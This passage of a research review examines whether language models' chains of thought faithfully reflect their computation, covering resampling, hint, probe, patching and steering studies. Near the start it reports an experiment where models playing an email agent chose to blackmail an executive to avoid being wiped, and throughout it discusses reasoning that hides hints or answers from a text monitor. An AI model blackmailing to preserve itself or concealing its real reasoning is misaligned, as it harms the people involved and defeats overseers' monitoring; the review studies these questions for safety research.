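Even if the new sentence is different, the model may bring back the old idea later. If "let me check the units place" is removed, the model might write it two sentences later, and the answer would not change because the check still took place. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by cutting the text each time the idea returns and having the model try again from there. They call the number of rounds before the idea disappears the sentence's resilience, and they measure the sentence's importance using only continuations where the idea never returns.

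Macar and colleagues applied this to a decision rather than a calculation. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe it that afternoon and that Kyle is having an affair. From each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail.

Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Removing them hardly changed the model's choices (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). With only two possible choices, that would be a shift from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. The simpler measure, which didn't account for removed ideas coming back, had made all the categories look about equally important.

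Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival statements are post-hoc rationalizations. They do not conclude that self-preservation plays no part, because their method examines only text. The emails about the shutdown remain in the prompt throughout and could influence the model even if it writes nothing about survival.

In the same study, the researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the models' chains of thought. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from other models or from the same model in a different context. The inserted sentences had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. When the researchers instead regenerated a sentence until the model produced a similar thought of its own, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely.

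Macar and colleagues also recorded how often an inserted sentence had no visible effect on the text immediately after it:

| Task | Handwritten sentence | Regenerated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% |

In the first two tasks, an experimenter who inserted a handwritten doubt and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model does not respond to doubts. The pattern was reversed in mathematics, so handwritten edits do not always understate a step's influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

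Regeneration also distinguishes a sentence that leads to a decision from one that only reports it. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it nearly always rejected the applicant, but the sentence had a tiny effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the outcome. If the text were held fixed instead of regenerated, the same sentence could look very important because it states an answer the model can repeat.

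### Nudged reasoning

Something a model's chain of thought never mentions can also influence the model. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

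They then copied the beginning of each chain of thought into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue, repeating this 100 times for each sentence where the copied text could end. The more text they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This increase was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. Since the model could no longer see the hint, the hint could only have influenced the answer through the written reasoning.

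Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that the hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back over a step. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, which suggests that the hint also made the model less likely to question its reasoning. They regard the reasoning as genuine but biased, rather than a false account of a decision the model had already made.

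The copying experiment does not settle that question. A persuasive case written after a model had already accepted the professor's answer would also sway a model that had not seen the hint, and a long argument for B would tend to become more convincing as it went on. The researchers' view has better support in the finding that hints of this kind fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be surprising if the model just adopted the hinted answer and justified it. But that figure covers all questions, while the copied texts come only from questions where the hint had an effect.

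### Editing a checklist or a query

When a reasoning step is written in ordinary text, it is often unclear what answer should follow if the step is edited. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having models fill in a structure that determines the answer. In a chemistry rubric, for example, the model enters true or false for each point that a student's answer should contain, and the grade is the sum of the marks for the true entries. If someone changes one entry from true to false, only one new grade is correct.

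The researchers tested 12 models on four tasks, with the Qwen models' reasoning mode turned off. Each model produced a structure and an answer. The researchers then edited the structure, either correcting a wrong one or planting an error in a right one, and asked for the answer again. The table shows how often the answers of the two largest models matched what the structure implied:

| Task and structure | Qwen3-235B, own structure | Qwen3-235B, edited | Llama 3.1 70B, own structure | Llama 3.1 70B, edited |
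|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry (rubric) | 83% | 83% | 70% | 77% |
| Checking a claim (yes-or-no questions) | 45% | 12% | 81% | 74% |
| Checking a statement against a table (verification query) | 66% | 77% | 47% | 64% |
| Predicting a program's output (execution trace) | 74% | 17% | 60% | 47% |

Somov and colleagues conclude that models treat such structures as "influential context" and do not reliably base their answers on them. Their main measure is the share of cases where the answer matched the original structure but not the edited one. This share cannot be negative, so it shows a drop even on the table task, where both models followed edited queries more often than their own. The raw figures suggest a narrower conclusion. Both models followed an edited rubric at least as well as their own, while the larger model mostly ignored an edited execution trace.

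The difference probably depends on whether the model can get the answer another way. A capable model can work out a short program's output from the code, but it cannot easily grade an answer without adding up the rubric scores. If the trace contains a planted error, a model that ignores it and gives the program's true output counts as unfaithful. So does a model that compares the trace with the code, finds the mistake and corrects it, although a test of verification should count that as a success.

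Careful checking is unlikely to explain all the failures, though. If models were rejecting edits because they had found them to be wrong, they should have followed corrections more often than planted errors, but in most cases they did the reverse. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could plant errors only in structures a model had got right and correct only those it had got wrong, so the corrected cases were probably harder. Even so, there is no sign that models were mainly resisting bad edits.

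Some failures may have been mistakes in working out the answer. Most of the problem disappeared when an external program computed the answer from the structure. But the program also kept the model from answering from the original question, so the result doesn't show whether that or calculation mistakes had caused the failures. Stronger instructions helped only a little, and training the models to follow edited structures helped much more.

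Whatever the cause, a model's failure to follow a corrected checklist matters to anyone who wants to correct the checklist and rely on the result. The failure is less direct evidence about whether the model used its original checklist, because a model might use the list while writing it and then answer from the question when asked a second time.

### When scrambled reasoning still helps

Deleting reasoning can make answers worse even if the model was not following its logic, because the words alone can help.

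Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested how much of the benefit depends on the order of the text. One model wrote a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question, and then a model read the finished text and answered. Sometimes the same model did both. The researchers used models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families and three sets of questions, on professional subjects, logic and medicine. These are the results for one pairing, over 1,500 questions:

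| Text supplied with the question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| All the words in random order | 69.6% |
| Groups of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Original chain of thought | 84.2% |

The original text raised accuracy by 34.3 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences kept 98% of that gain, shuffling groups of three words kept 83%, and shuffling every word kept 57%. The pattern was similar for the other pairings and on mathematics problems with open answers, although some of those needed slightly longer groups of words.

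Wang and Wei tested the simplest explanation, that the model found the answer in the jumbled text. Removing every sentence that declared an answer made little or no difference. Replacing words from the correct option with words from a wrong one lowered accuracy, but the model chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the words had to come from reasoning about the question. They conclude that most of the benefit of a finished chain of thought comes from its words and the short phrases they form.

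This is strong evidence against inferring logical reasoning from a drop in accuracy. In that pairing, deleting the text lowered the model's accuracy by 34 points, but more than half of the gain remained when the text no longer contained any arguments to follow. The result does not show that the reasoning was unnecessary when the first model wrote it. A chain of thought about a medical question might begin with a list of symptoms and narrow down the possible causes. Once it has named the right disease and its mechanism, those words remain useful in any order, but the model may have needed the original order to reach them.

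Removing explicit statements of the answer does not solve this problem, because intermediate conclusions can still point to it. Like the True-Thinking Score, the experiment measures what a model gains from reading finished text. It also cannot show whether the text contained a check that worked, because the first model made any corrections before the researchers shuffled the words.

Wang and Wei cite a 2023 study by Boshi Wang and colleagues, which found that worked examples in a prompt kept much of their benefit even when their reasoning steps were invalid. The model still wrote its own chain of thought, so it may have learned from the examples what kind of steps to write and then reasoned correctly.

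Wang and Wei also cite a 2024 study by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, which found that meaningless filler words could replace reasoning steps on some artificial tasks. On such tasks, deleting text could make answers worse regardless of what the text said. However, Lanham and colleagues found that filler dots did not improve answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions.

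## Looking for the answer inside the model

The tests described so far change what a model reads or writes and then compare its answers. Researchers can also leave the text alone and examine the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. They can sometimes find the final answer there while the model is still writing about the alternatives. This could mean that the remaining reasoning does nothing, but only if the model is relying on the answer that the researchers found.

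### Four ways to look inside

The simplest probe researchers train is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. If the probe does well on new questions, the activations contain information about the answer in an accessible form, but the model itself may not use that information.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. A model converts its last layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. It shows which tokens score highest at that layer, though later layers may discard them.

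Activation patching tests whether particular activations causally affect a model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on two problems with different answers, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run now gives the first problem's answer. If it does, those activations can control the answer, at least in a run altered this way.

Causal mediation analysis separates the direct effect of a change in the question on the answer from the effect that passes through an intermediate step, such as the chain of thought. The experimenter changes the question while holding the reasoning fixed, then changes the reasoning while holding the question fixed. This can show that some of the question's effect passes through the written reasoning, but not that the reasoning describes that effect accurately.

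### Readable answers that the model does not need

A probe can decode an answer from activations that contain the information needed to compute it, even if the model has not yet done so. It can also find an answer that the model has computed but will not use. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used patching in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* to check whether models relied on the information that probes could decode.

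They gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. Worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to set out the steps: copy the equations, find that B is 5, substitute it and find that A is 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. They counted a value as available once a probe could read it more than 90% of the time.

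In Qwen2.5-7B, no probe reached that level for either variable before the chain of thought began; the best accuracy was 17.9% for A and 50.5% for B. As the model wrote its steps, these figures rose to 97.4% and 100%, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Eight other models showed much the same pattern.

Kudo and colleagues then patched in activations from other problems. When they patched the equation "B = 2 + 3" where the model had copied it into its chain of thought, the model gave a different value for B. When they patched the same equation in the question, almost nothing changed, although a probe could recover B's value there about half the time. So the model had some information about B early on, but it had little influence on what the model wrote. In models from other families, patching the question had a weak effect.

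Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models work out their answers as they write and that the chains of thought are faithful. This conclusion is well supported for these problems, which they designed to need several steps. They acknowledge that it may not hold when a question is easy enough to answer without written reasoning.

### Reasoning Theater

On questions that mostly require recall, the final answer is often readable much earlier. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. It used 5,280 questions from MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU exam with known errors marked, and the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, which require graduate-level biology, chemistry or physics. Every question had four options.

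At each stage of the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- An attention probe combined the activations from all the tokens so far, giving more weight to the informative ones.
- The model itself gave a forced answer.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged which option the model was heading for. This monitor could decline to choose.

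Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer is much more accurate than the monitor, because the model then has an answer that its text does not reveal. On MMLU, probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

The researchers compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means that the answer became predictable from the text about as fast as from the activations.

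| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers call the reasoning on the harder questions genuine. That description fits DeepSeek-R1 much better than GPT-OSS, whose difference on GPQA-Diamond was still more than half of its difference on MMLU.

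The monitor was also at a disadvantage because it was told to decline rather than guess too early, and to treat neutral discussion of an option as no evidence either way, whereas the probe always had to pick an answer. A model that discusses every option before choosing one will look performative by this measure, even if the discussion could have changed its answer.

The best probe's accuracy also rose with model size. Averaged over the whole reasoning, its accuracy on MMLU was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. Lanham and colleagues found a similar trend when they removed all the reasoning, and the same caution applies, since larger models get more first answers right.

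A probe can fail even when the activations contain the answer, in a form the probe cannot detect. On the same DeepSeek-R1 activations where the attention probe averaged 88%, a linear probe that looked at one token at a time scored 32%, when guessing would give about 25%. Kudo and colleagues used single-token linear probes, so their low scores before the chain of thought do not rule out an earlier answer. However, they trained a separate probe for each position in a fixed format, which makes the task easier than finding an answer anywhere in free-form reasoning.

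### Backtracking and "aha" moments

If a model had already settled on its answer and was writing out reasoning it did not use, it might write "wait" or "I see now" as often when it was confident as when it was not. Boppana and colleagues tested this by having Gemini label three kinds of turning point: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They counted a response as highly confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. Of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, 215 met this standard.

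Those responses had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Turning points were only about twice as common in the less confident responses, although the abstract describes them as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. Difficulty may also explain the difference, since harder questions could both lower confidence and cause more turning points.

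Boppana and colleagues also tested whether reconsiderations tended to follow sharp changes in the probe's confidence. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after such a change as elsewhere. That did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent. Changing the number of steps or the size of the shift altered the pattern considerably. They therefore claim a link between turning points and uncertainty over a whole response, but not a reliable one from moment to moment.

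They regard a turning point in a confident response as a sign of unfaithfulness. But the same pattern would appear if the model rechecked a confident answer, found no error and remained confident. The definition of a highly confident response excludes every case where rechecking lowered the model's confidence.

### Is a confident model performing?

The researchers, most of whom work at the company Goodfire, explain in its online summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that they do not mean to accuse models of deception. They add that a model trying only to be accurate may be rational to keep reasoning while it is confident. These concessions matter because "performative" suggests text written for show.

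Calling a model's reasoning a "performance" can mean either that the model doesn't reveal its confidence or that its text has no effect. A doctor who is 90% sure of a diagnosis may go through the alternatives before naming it, and few people would call that a performance. Boppana and colleagues report that their probes are well calibrated, so when a probe is 90% confident, the model should end with a different answer about one time in ten, which makes checking the answer worthwhile.

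One of their own examples shows why. The question was what a `print` statement would output in Python 3. The probe predicted option B, which would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered each choice. At step 38, the model noticed that the question was about Python 3 and corrected itself. The researchers present this as genuine reasoning, and it is, but shortly before step 38 the probe would have suggested that the model was confident and had no reasoning left to do.

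The paper's example of performative reasoning is a question about the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence did not change. Three rounds seem excessive for a check, so the label "performative" is more persuasive here. But the probe cannot show whether the model would have changed its answer if one of those rounds had found a problem.

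The experiments on stopping early give some evidence about what the later text is worth. The researchers stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident enough, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire gives these results, with a confidence threshold of 95% for DeepSeek-R1:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved on MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Tokens saved on GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% |
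| Share of original accuracy kept on MMLU | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| Share of original accuracy kept on GPQA-Diamond | 100.8% | 98.2% |

With a lower threshold of 80%, stopping DeepSeek-R1 early on GPQA-Diamond saved half the tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy.

If a model was originally right 90% of the time, keeping 96.7% of that accuracy would leave it right 87% of the time, and its errors would rise from 10% to 13%, or by nearly a third. For both models, the loss was larger on MMLU, where the reasoning was supposedly performative, than on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond test set had only 157 questions, so the difference may be chance, and some of the lost accuracy may come from probe errors. Even so, much of the later text on easy questions seems to be unnecessary most of the time but to prevent some mistakes, like the check in the toy model.

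### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

A model's text can also carry the influence of something it doesn't mention. Zaman and Srivastava tested this with three small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on science and commonsense questions. They added a hint that favored an answer the model had not chosen, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. When models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their chains of thought didn't mention the hint, regardless of the model, question set or type of hint.

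They then used mediation analysis to find out whether those chains of thought had helped to change the answer. The method combines each version of the question with each version of the reasoning. These invented figures are for the probability of the hinted answer:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Question with the hint | 0.35 | 0.90 |

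- Direct effect of the hint = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25
- Indirect effect through the reasoning = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30
- Total effect = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

The direct and indirect effects do not have to add up to the total. Here their sum is smaller because the hint and the reasoning reinforce each other. If either had been enough alone, both effects would have been large and their sum would have exceeded the total.

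With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for every model and question set. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect when the hint was metadata that gave the answer outright, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option. The reasoning worked partly by making the other options less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava also applied the logit lens to chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. At some positions, words such as "professor" were among the top five candidates in a middle layer. These positions were often near the word "answer", after a contrasting word such as "however", or at the start of a numbered step. The hint was evidently still available to the model there. But the researchers selected positions where such words appeared, and the logit lens cannot show that those words affected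 what the model wrote next.

The mediation results are stronger evidence, and they suggest that a chain of thought can affect the answer even if it leaves out a known influence. They do not show that the reasoning was sound or that the model wrote it before settling on the answer. As with the texts that Macar and colleagues copied, a justification for an answer already chosen could have the same effect. Llama-3-8B also sometimes wrote nothing after a hint. If the analysis included those empty chains, part of the indirect effect would come from removing the original reasoning rather than from the content of the new text.

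### A reasoning horizon

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how the influence of a step depends on its position. They used three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters and 100 problems from each of three tasks: arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles about invented creatures, and working out which bracket should close a sequence. They altered one step, removed everything after it, and recorded the margin between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one. Their measure is

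100 × (original margin − margin after alteration) ÷ |original margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75. A negative result means the model favored the right answer more strongly after the alteration.

Ye and colleagues call the step with the highest average result the reasoning horizon. They report that it consistently falls 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and they suggest cutting the steps after it. But in their detailed results, only three of the nine combinations of model and task fall in that range. For two of the models, the horizon was the last of 16 steps on the logic puzzles, so there was nothing after it to cut, and step 11 of 12 on the bracket task.

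A low result for a late step is also hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that the earlier steps, which they left intact, may already have been enough to produce the answer. They also kept only problems that the models had solved, so any late checks had very little to correct.

On the logic puzzles, Gemma-2-9B was right 99% of the time and had an average result of −52.5. Ye and colleagues interpret this as post-hoc rationalization. But altering the model's text changed its margin by about half, so the model was responding to that text. The wording of the alterations may have contributed to the negative result. One example changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the added "no" could push a model toward answering "false" on puzzles where "false" is the correct answer.

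In the bracket task, a probe could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations 82% of the time, but the model solved none of the problems. This supports the general warning that readable information may go unused, but it does not show that the model knew the answer and failed to give it. In the examples that Ye and colleagues give, each step ends by stating the number of open brackets, and they probed the activations at the end of the step, so the probe may only have been reading back what the text had just supplied. The number also does not determine the answer, since "[{" and "{[" both leave two brackets open but need different closing brackets next.

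### Steps that compute and steps that justify

In the Brown University study *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) examined one simple kind of reasoning in detail. (This is not the Kang of *First Try Matters*.) They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers and put its working into a standard form, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546." They made 256 of these chains, altered a number in one step, and checked whether the model's next result followed from the altered number.

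On average, it did so 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to repeat the sum it had just reached, it repeated the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. The researchers infer that when the model gave the original sum, it had determined its answer independently of the chain of thought. That inference is too strong, because "541 + 5" was still in the text and the model could have added the numbers again.

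They then let the model continue after the alteration, and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to the final answer | 3.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Reasoned from the error but stated the right answer | 13.3% |

In an example of the third kind, the researchers changed the start of a sum in the model's reasoning to 252 + 500, when the correct sum was 252 + 175. The model continued with "− 325" and reached the correct total, 427. The written steps alone don't explain why it subtracted 325, so it must have used something else, such as the original numbers in the question, and written a step that made the result look consistent.

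Kang and colleagues treat the first two kinds as signs of reasoning and the last two as justification, but they warn that a correction could also be a justification if the model rejected the number because it already had the right total. The 60 continuations came from only five addition problems, so the percentages are rough. Another language model sorted all 3,072 continuations and put 66.6% in the first group and 11.7% in the second.

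After a step was altered, the model often gave substantial probability to both the original result and the altered one. Kang and colleagues conclude that at most steps the model was computing and justifying at once, to different degrees.

### When the test changes the mechanism

The most important finding came from asking why the altered numbers so often had no effect. In the chain above, the number 511 appears twice before the model writes 541. The researchers changed one copy, then the other, then both:

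| Altered number | Next result followed the alteration |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The model followed the number every time when the copies matched, although altering either copy alone would suggest that it hardly used the number. The same pattern held for the final answer. The model always gave the original answer when the researchers altered only the last statement of the sum, but it gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time when they altered the last two.

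The model was apparently reacting to the inconsistency the researchers had created. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, on 20 unaltered addition problems. They then imposed those patterns on runs in which they had changed the second 511. This prevented the model from shifting its attention away from the altered number, and the share of results that followed the alteration rose from 21.1% to 73.3%.

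Imposing any fixed attention pattern might disturb a model, so the researchers also imposed patterns from runs that contained an alteration. The share was then only 14.7%, so the increase depended on using the pattern from a normal run. It seems that the model normally relied on the second 511, and that altering the number made it rely on something else.

A further experiment fits this explanation. The model usually followed the altered number when the researchers patched it into the middle layers, roughly 5 to 19, but usually kept the original result when they patched it in earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers detect an inconsistency soon enough for later layers to work around it, and that the result is already fixed by the last layers.

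This is a problem for any ablation that relies on an unchanged answer. Suppose that a model normally uses a passage on a share *u* of runs, and that damaging the passage triggers a backup that restores the original answer on a share *b* of those runs. The experimenter will see the answer change on a share

*u*(1 − *b*)

If ablating the passage changes 21.1% of results, the model may use the passage 21.1% of the time and have no backup, or it may use the passage every time and have a backup that works 78.9% of the time. If we estimate normal use at 73.3%, the backup would have hidden about 71% of that use. The passage looks unused when the backup works, even though the backup may do nothing in a normal run.

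Deleting text could also trigger a backup, since the model may find the same number elsewhere or work it out from the question. Kang and colleagues note that earlier work, including work on the Hydra effect, mostly found backups that did the same job as the part they replaced. In their experiments, switching to the backup also changed whether the written steps described what the model was doing, and changing one number was enough to trigger the switch.

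An intervention can hide a model's normal use of an activation if the answer stays the same, but it can also exaggerate that use if the answer changes. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others in which altering an activation that normally had no influence opened a dormant pathway and changed the output. Probes avoid both problems because they don't alter the run, but for the same reason they can't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

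The study covers one easy task and mainly one model. Its attention experiment focused on a single step, and the pattern was weaker at other steps. Harder problems may leave a model with fewer alternatives to its written work, since it may be unable to get some results any other way.

The possibility of a backup does not prove that the model used any particular passage. Proving that requires showing that the answer changes when the backup is unavailable, as Kang and colleagues did by altering both copies of a number. Their result also suggests that when altering only one copy left the answer unchanged, the model had compared that number with the rest of its working and rejected it because it did not fit. If so, the test recorded the step as unused even though the model had checked it.

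## Giving the model a wrong first answer

If a model's first answer is right, the model will normally end with the same answer whether its reasoning checks that answer or justifies it. The two kinds of reasoning should lead to different results when the first answer is wrong, so some experimenters try to give the model a wrong one.

### What each kind of reasoning predicts

Suppose a model starts with 14 as the square root of 144 and then reasons about it. The model should drop 14 and usually arrive at 12 if the reasoning checks the answer, but keep 14 and argue for it if the reasoning justifies the answer.

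The test needs two comparisons. The first is to block the reasoning and have the model answer at once. If the reasoning was a check, the model should keep more of the wrong answers without it, but if it was a justification, blocking it should make no difference. The second is to give the model right first answers as well, which a good check should leave unchanged. Otherwise, a model that changed every answer would look like an excellent checker.

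Planting wrong first answers measures the toy model's d directly, and planting right ones measures f. The test needs few questions. If d = 0.6, four wrong first answers give a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

### Steering toward the other answer

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used steering to push models toward wrong answers. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. None was a reasoning model, but all were prompted to think step by step. Every question had two possible answers, which can be treated as yes and no.

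They first looked for the answer before the reasoning began. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt for 500 questions per task, then subtracted the average for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes":

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

This probe predicts "yes" more strongly when the activations for a new question point more closely in the direction of w. Cox and colleagues scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

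They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task, and replaced the reasoning either with dots or with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges cover the five models:

| Task | Probe's AUC | Answer changed with dots | Answer changed with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
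| Judging claims about sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most. We would expect this if the models worked out those answers as they wrote.

The anachronism results show that deleting the reasoning can be misleading as a test. The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and removing the reasoning rarely changed the answer. Yet wrong reasoning overturned more than half of the answers in every model, so the early answers could still change. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly". The text could clearly affect what the models answered, though they were not checking well, since they gave up right answers for wrong ones.

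For the steering experiment, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations toward the other answer:

x′ = x + αw

Here x is the activation and α sets the strength and direction of the steering. Steering flipped more than half of the answers in many settings, but a model reduced to guessing between two options would also change about half of its answers. Random vectors of the same size approached that rate at high strengths. Steering with w was more effective, especially in the two largest models, so the direction w is related to the answer.

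### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a model from OpenAI, classify the reasoning in runs where steering had produced a wrong answer. They were looking for two failures:

- **Confabulation:** the model states a false premise that supports the wrong answer. Told that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament, one model wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada could have won.
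- **Non-entailment:** the premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow. Told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, another model repeated that they are the cheapest, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

The researchers later rechecked a random sample of 200 classifications. GPT-5-mini had originally labeled 108 of them hallucination, the researchers' term for a false premise combined with a conclusion that does not follow. It had labeled another 47 confabulation, 40 non-entailment, and five sound, the last presumably by mistake. Hallucination became more common as the steering grew stronger, and one strongly steered model wrote about the "choyevness" of a phrase. In many of these runs, steering seems to have damaged the model's reasoning in general, leaving it unable to check anything.

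Confabulation and non-entailment are also weaker evidence of justification than they appear, because any argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a faulty inference. If a model made an ordinary mistake and reached a wrong answer by reasoning from it, its argument would fall into the same categories. To show justification, the researchers would need evidence that the model had the wrong answer before it produced the argument.

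### Steering that never stopped

Steering could supply that evidence if it gave the model a wrong first answer and then stopped. Cox and colleagues instead added the vector at every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the final answer. Each failure could therefore have happened without the model starting from a wrong answer and defending it. In the limes example, the model may have reasoned correctly before the vector changed its final answer. In the golf example, the vector may have made the model misread who finished above whom, and the wrong answer then followed from its reasoning.

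The researchers acknowledge that the vector may have acted directly on the final answer, and they leave it to future work to stop steering before the answer. They argue that the confabulations fit the wrong answer too well to come from a general collapse. That seems right for the coherent confabulations, but it does not show whether the answer or the false premise came first.

Continued steering also biases the test against verification. If the model checks its answer and finds that limes are indeed the cheapest, the vector still pushes it toward "implausible" when it acts on that result. Because the steering weakens the check as well as changing the first answer, a failure to correct that answer is little evidence of what the model would have done if the steering had ended.

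Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* that a vector can even suppress checking without favoring any particular answer. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. In 84% to 89% of chains of thought, the model proposed only one answer but typically stated it five to nine times. To find a direction for confidence, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after proposed answers and took the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings.

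Adding this direction just after a proposed answer made the model 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to continue with a word such as "wait" or "but", and subtracting it made such words 36 to 42 points more likely. When the researchers started adding it at a proposed answer partway through the reasoning and continued from there, the models proposed an answer about four fewer times and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. So if a vector meant to plant an answer also raises a model's confidence, the model may skip a check it would otherwise make.

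### Steering decisions to call a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of answer, the decision to call a software tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of tool-use problems, When2Call and BFCL.

Before the models wrote any reasoning, a linear probe could predict the decision with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and problem set, and above 0.95 in three. The probe became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Its early prediction matched its final one more than 80% of the time. Probe errors probably explain some of the disagreements, but the reasoning may also have changed some decisions.

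The researchers then steered the models toward or away from calling a tool, using 100 held-out examples for each direction. These are the shares of decisions that flipped under the strongest steering:

| | Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from a call | 49% | 18% | 11% |
| When2Call, toward a call | 62% | 29% | 21% |
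| BFCL, away from a call | 26% | 20% | 58% |
| BFCL, toward a call | 53% | 27% | 79% |

The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79% for the share of decisions flipped across models and problem sets, although the weakest steering flipped only 3% of GLM's decisions in one setting. A control vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

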